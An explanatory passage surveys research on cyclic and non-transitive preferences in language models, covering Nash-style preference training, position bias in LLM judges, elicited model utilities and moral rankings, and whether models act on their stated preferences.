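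*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) credits an earlier paper from the same year with first using this approach in learning from human feedback. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* added an algorithm, Nash-MD, in which the chatbot competes against a mixture of its current and original versions, and reported experiments on summarising text.

Later work tries to reach the equilibrium more reliably. A chatbot that trains against itself could keep circling, as the rock-paper-scissors players did when they switched to the best reply. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) finds that a simple method of self-play may be unstable, adds a step to stabilise it, proves that the training converges, and tests the method on language models. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) proposes another algorithm and uses the duality gap, which is zero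 only at an equilibrium, much as exploitability is zero only for the even mixture. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) extends the game to diffusion models, which generate images and other data by removing noise step by step.

All these methods deal with cycles in the choices of a group. Training a chatbot this way doesn't give it cyclic preferences. But the game shares a weakness with the probable-winner rule: it counts how many raters prefer an answer and ignores how strongly they prefer it. An answer that 51% of raters slightly prefer will beat one that the other 49% think is far better.

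### Language models as judges

Human raters are slow and expensive, so developers often use a language model as the judge. When one model compares the same three answers in pairs and its verdicts form a cycle, a mixture of raters or prompts cannot explain it.

Xu and colleagues looked for such cycles in AlpacaEval, a test that ranks models by how often a judge prefers their answers to those of a fixed baseline model. They used two older OpenAI models, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, as judges. On each prompt, each judge compared the answers of three models in pairs, twice in each order, and the researchers averaged the verdicts. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were non-transitive on 4% to 8.5% of prompts, with the highest rate when the three models were about equally good. GPT-3.5-Turbo's were non-transitive on 21% to 23% of prompts in every set of models, only slightly below the 25% that coin tosses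 would give.

Part of the explanation is position bias, a judge's tendency to favour whichever answer comes first, or whichever comes second. If a judge always picks the first answer and we show it A then B, B then C, and C then A, it will pick A over B, B over C and C over A, which looks like a cycle. If we also show it each pair in reverse, its verdicts cancel out and show no preference among the answers.

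Swapping the order of the answers reversed at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three verdicts on more than 96% of prompts. GPT-4-Turbo was much steadier, and most of its cycles came from prompts where order mattered. But it also produced some cycles on prompts where all three verdicts were the same in both orders, so position bias can't be the whole cause. Xu and colleagues suggest that when answers are close in quality, the judge's hidden criteria may work like rock-paper-scissors. Noise is a less likely explanation for these remaining cycles because the researchers had set the judge's randomness to its lowest level, but two runs in each order can't rule it out.

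Improving a judge doesn't always reduce cycles. Xu and colleagues found that asking the judge to reason step by step reduced its position bias but made non-transitive verdicts more common. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) similarly reports that step-by-step reasoning made pairwise rankings more accurate but less transitive. In that study, though, GPT-4o, the stronger judge, was more transitive than Llama-3.1-8B.

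When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all prompts, they found no cycles among 20 models. This is the reverse of the three-prompt example, where each prompt gave a consistent ranking but the total formed a cycle. The win rates still didn't fit a single scale. GPT-4-Turbo's own answers drew with GPT-4o's, which beat Claude 3 Opus's 68% of the time. GPT-4-Turbo should therefore also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%. Small discrepancies like this changed the rankings, and only 20% of the models kept the same rank whichever of the 20 served as the baseline. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend comparing every model with every other.

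A judge that only gives verdicts loses nothing when they form a cycle, but someone who acts on them might lose money. Suppose a company's software pays 10 cents for a new draft whenever the judge prefers it to the current one. If the verdicts on a prompt form a cycle among three drafts, a supplier could sell the company those same drafts over and over.

### Asking a model what it prefers

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models about their preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and had each model choose between pairs. They asked each question repeatedly, with the outcomes in both orders, and used the answers to estimate the probability that the model prefers one outcome to the other. From these probabilities, they calculated the chance that a model's preferences among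 three randomly drawn outcomes would form a cycle. That chance fell sharply as models became more capable, to below 1% for the largest.

This measures the relevant kind of cycle, because one model is ranking outcomes rather than contestants. The trend also matches the coherence argument's prediction, though exploiters are unlikely to have caused it, because nobody had been selling these models swaps. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found similarly few cycles when models chose between investment portfolios. The share of transitive triples ranged from 95.7% for a small Qwen model to 100% for the largest Llama model and OpenAI's frontier models, whereas coin tosses would give 75%. Position bias reappeared when two portfolios were nearly identical.

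In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested more strictly whether a model's choices fit a single ranking of seven moral principles, including fairness, loyalty and care for people's physical wellbeing. The model read two one-sentence descriptions, each of someone violating a different principle, and picked the worse violation. Each of five models judged all 21 pairs of principles at six levels of severity and in both orders of presentation, which gave 12 sets of choices per model. Wasson and colleagues read the probability of each answer directly from the model instead of asking repeatedly, so chance variation between answers can't explain the cycles they found.

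Only 36 of the 60 sets fitted a single ranking, even when a choice needed 50% probability to count. At 90%, the number fell to 8, and 6 of those came from GPT-5.2.

This test and the one in *Utility Engineering* count different things, so their failure rates can't be compared directly. Seven principles contain 35 sets of three, and a cycle in any of them rules out a ranking. If each set of three had an independent 1% chance of a cycle, about 30% of the sets of seven would contain at least one (1 − 0.99³⁵ ≈ 0.30). The sets of three overlap, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows that a 40% failure rate is compatible with cycles being rare. Random choices among seven principles would fit a ranking only about once in 416 attempts.

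The effect of the order in which the descriptions appear is more troubling. In 26 of 30 cases, swapping the two descriptions changed a model's ranking or the particular cycles that prevented one. In one case, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation in one order and as the second least bad in the other. Position bias can create a false ranking as well as a false cycle. If every question starts with the item that is higher on some list, a model that always picks the first item will seem to rank the items in the order of that list.

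Averaging can hide all this. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 probabilities for every pair of principles, four of the five models appeared to rank the principles consistently, all with physical harm first and disloyalty last. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings in the separate sets. Wasson and colleagues warn that pooling answers before testing for transitivity, in any study, may create order that wasn't there.

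Mazeika and colleagues pooled answers from both orders, so the warning applies to them. It isn't decisive, because averaging over both orders is also the standard way to cancel position bias, and because Wasson and colleagues averaged over different descriptions at the same time, so their result doesn't separate the effect of pooling orders from the effect of pooling descriptions. Mazeika and colleagues also found that the utilities of two models changed little when they varied the language, wording or labels of the questions. The safest reading is that the largest models' average answers contain few cycles, which leaves open how a model would answer any one question.

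### Several rankings inside one model?

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may hold several rankings, each transitive, and use different ones on different occasions. Its average answers could then cycle for the same reason that the votes of three raters do. They call this a "parliament of thoughts", but claim only that models behave as if it were true.

Seven models compared jokes, moral dilemmas about a runaway car, the populations of US cities, and the half-lives of radioactive atoms. Each task had 50 items, and each model compared every pair many times. The test was whether the answers could come from one scale of scores plus independent noise. If a model picks A over B 80% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, it must pick A over C at least 80% of the time for its answers to fit such a scale. A model that picks A over C only 60% of the time fails the test without having a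 cycle.

Nearly all the models failed on every task, and fixing the wording and order of the questions didn't change this. Some of the failures were real cycles. In the car dilemmas, gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. In most cases, a formula with several rankings predicted held-out answers at least as well as one with a single ranking. One model's answers to the car dilemmas required only one ranking, while another's required the equivalent of nearly five.

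We can't assume that these rankings describe what a model wants, because factual questions produce them too. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third by population in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. A cycle in answers about city sizes is a confusion about facts, and someone who bet against the model would profit from its false beliefs. Chawla and colleagues add that noise affecting several comparisons at once could look like multiple rankings, and that nobody has yet confirmed the rankings by independent means.

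Wasson and colleagues tested the same idea on moral choices and found that only 13 of their 60 sets could come from any mixture of rankings. Their models and questions were different, but their test is also very strict for a decisive model. A model can fail this test, too, without having a cycle. Suppose it picks A over B and B over C with probability 0.99 each. At least 98% of its rankings must then put A above C, so it fails the test if it picks A over C with probability 0.95, even though its order of preference is obvious.

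If a model draws a fresh ranking for each question, a trader could profit from it even without a cycle. Suppose the model picks X over Y half the time and Y over X the rest. The trader could keep offering to exchange one for the other for a small fee, and the model would accept about half of the offers. It would lose money because its preferences are unstable, which is a different fault from being cyclic.

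### Would a model pay for what it prefers?

A money pump also needs an agent that will give something up to get what it prefers. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested something close to this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first had seven models choose between outcomes, as Mazeika and colleagues had done. A single ranking for each model and subject predicted 94.4% of held-out choices, and the models' choices passed checks for transitivity.

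They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top or the bottom third of that model's own ranking. Other language models judged the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake. Entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Entries written after urging the models to do their best beat entries from an ordinary prompt 76.8% of the time, so the models could improve their work and the judges could notice. Letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference.

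This result weakens the case that a model's stated preferences expose it to a money pump. If a model won't write a better essay for an outcome it claims to prefer, we have little reason to expect it to pay for that outcome. But a model might still accept a trade for an outcome that it wouldn't work harder to get. Zhou and Ackerman also didn't test the most advanced models. A direct test would give a model a budget that it needs for its task, announce the three offers of the Upfront Money Pump in advance, and record whether it pays to keep what it already has.
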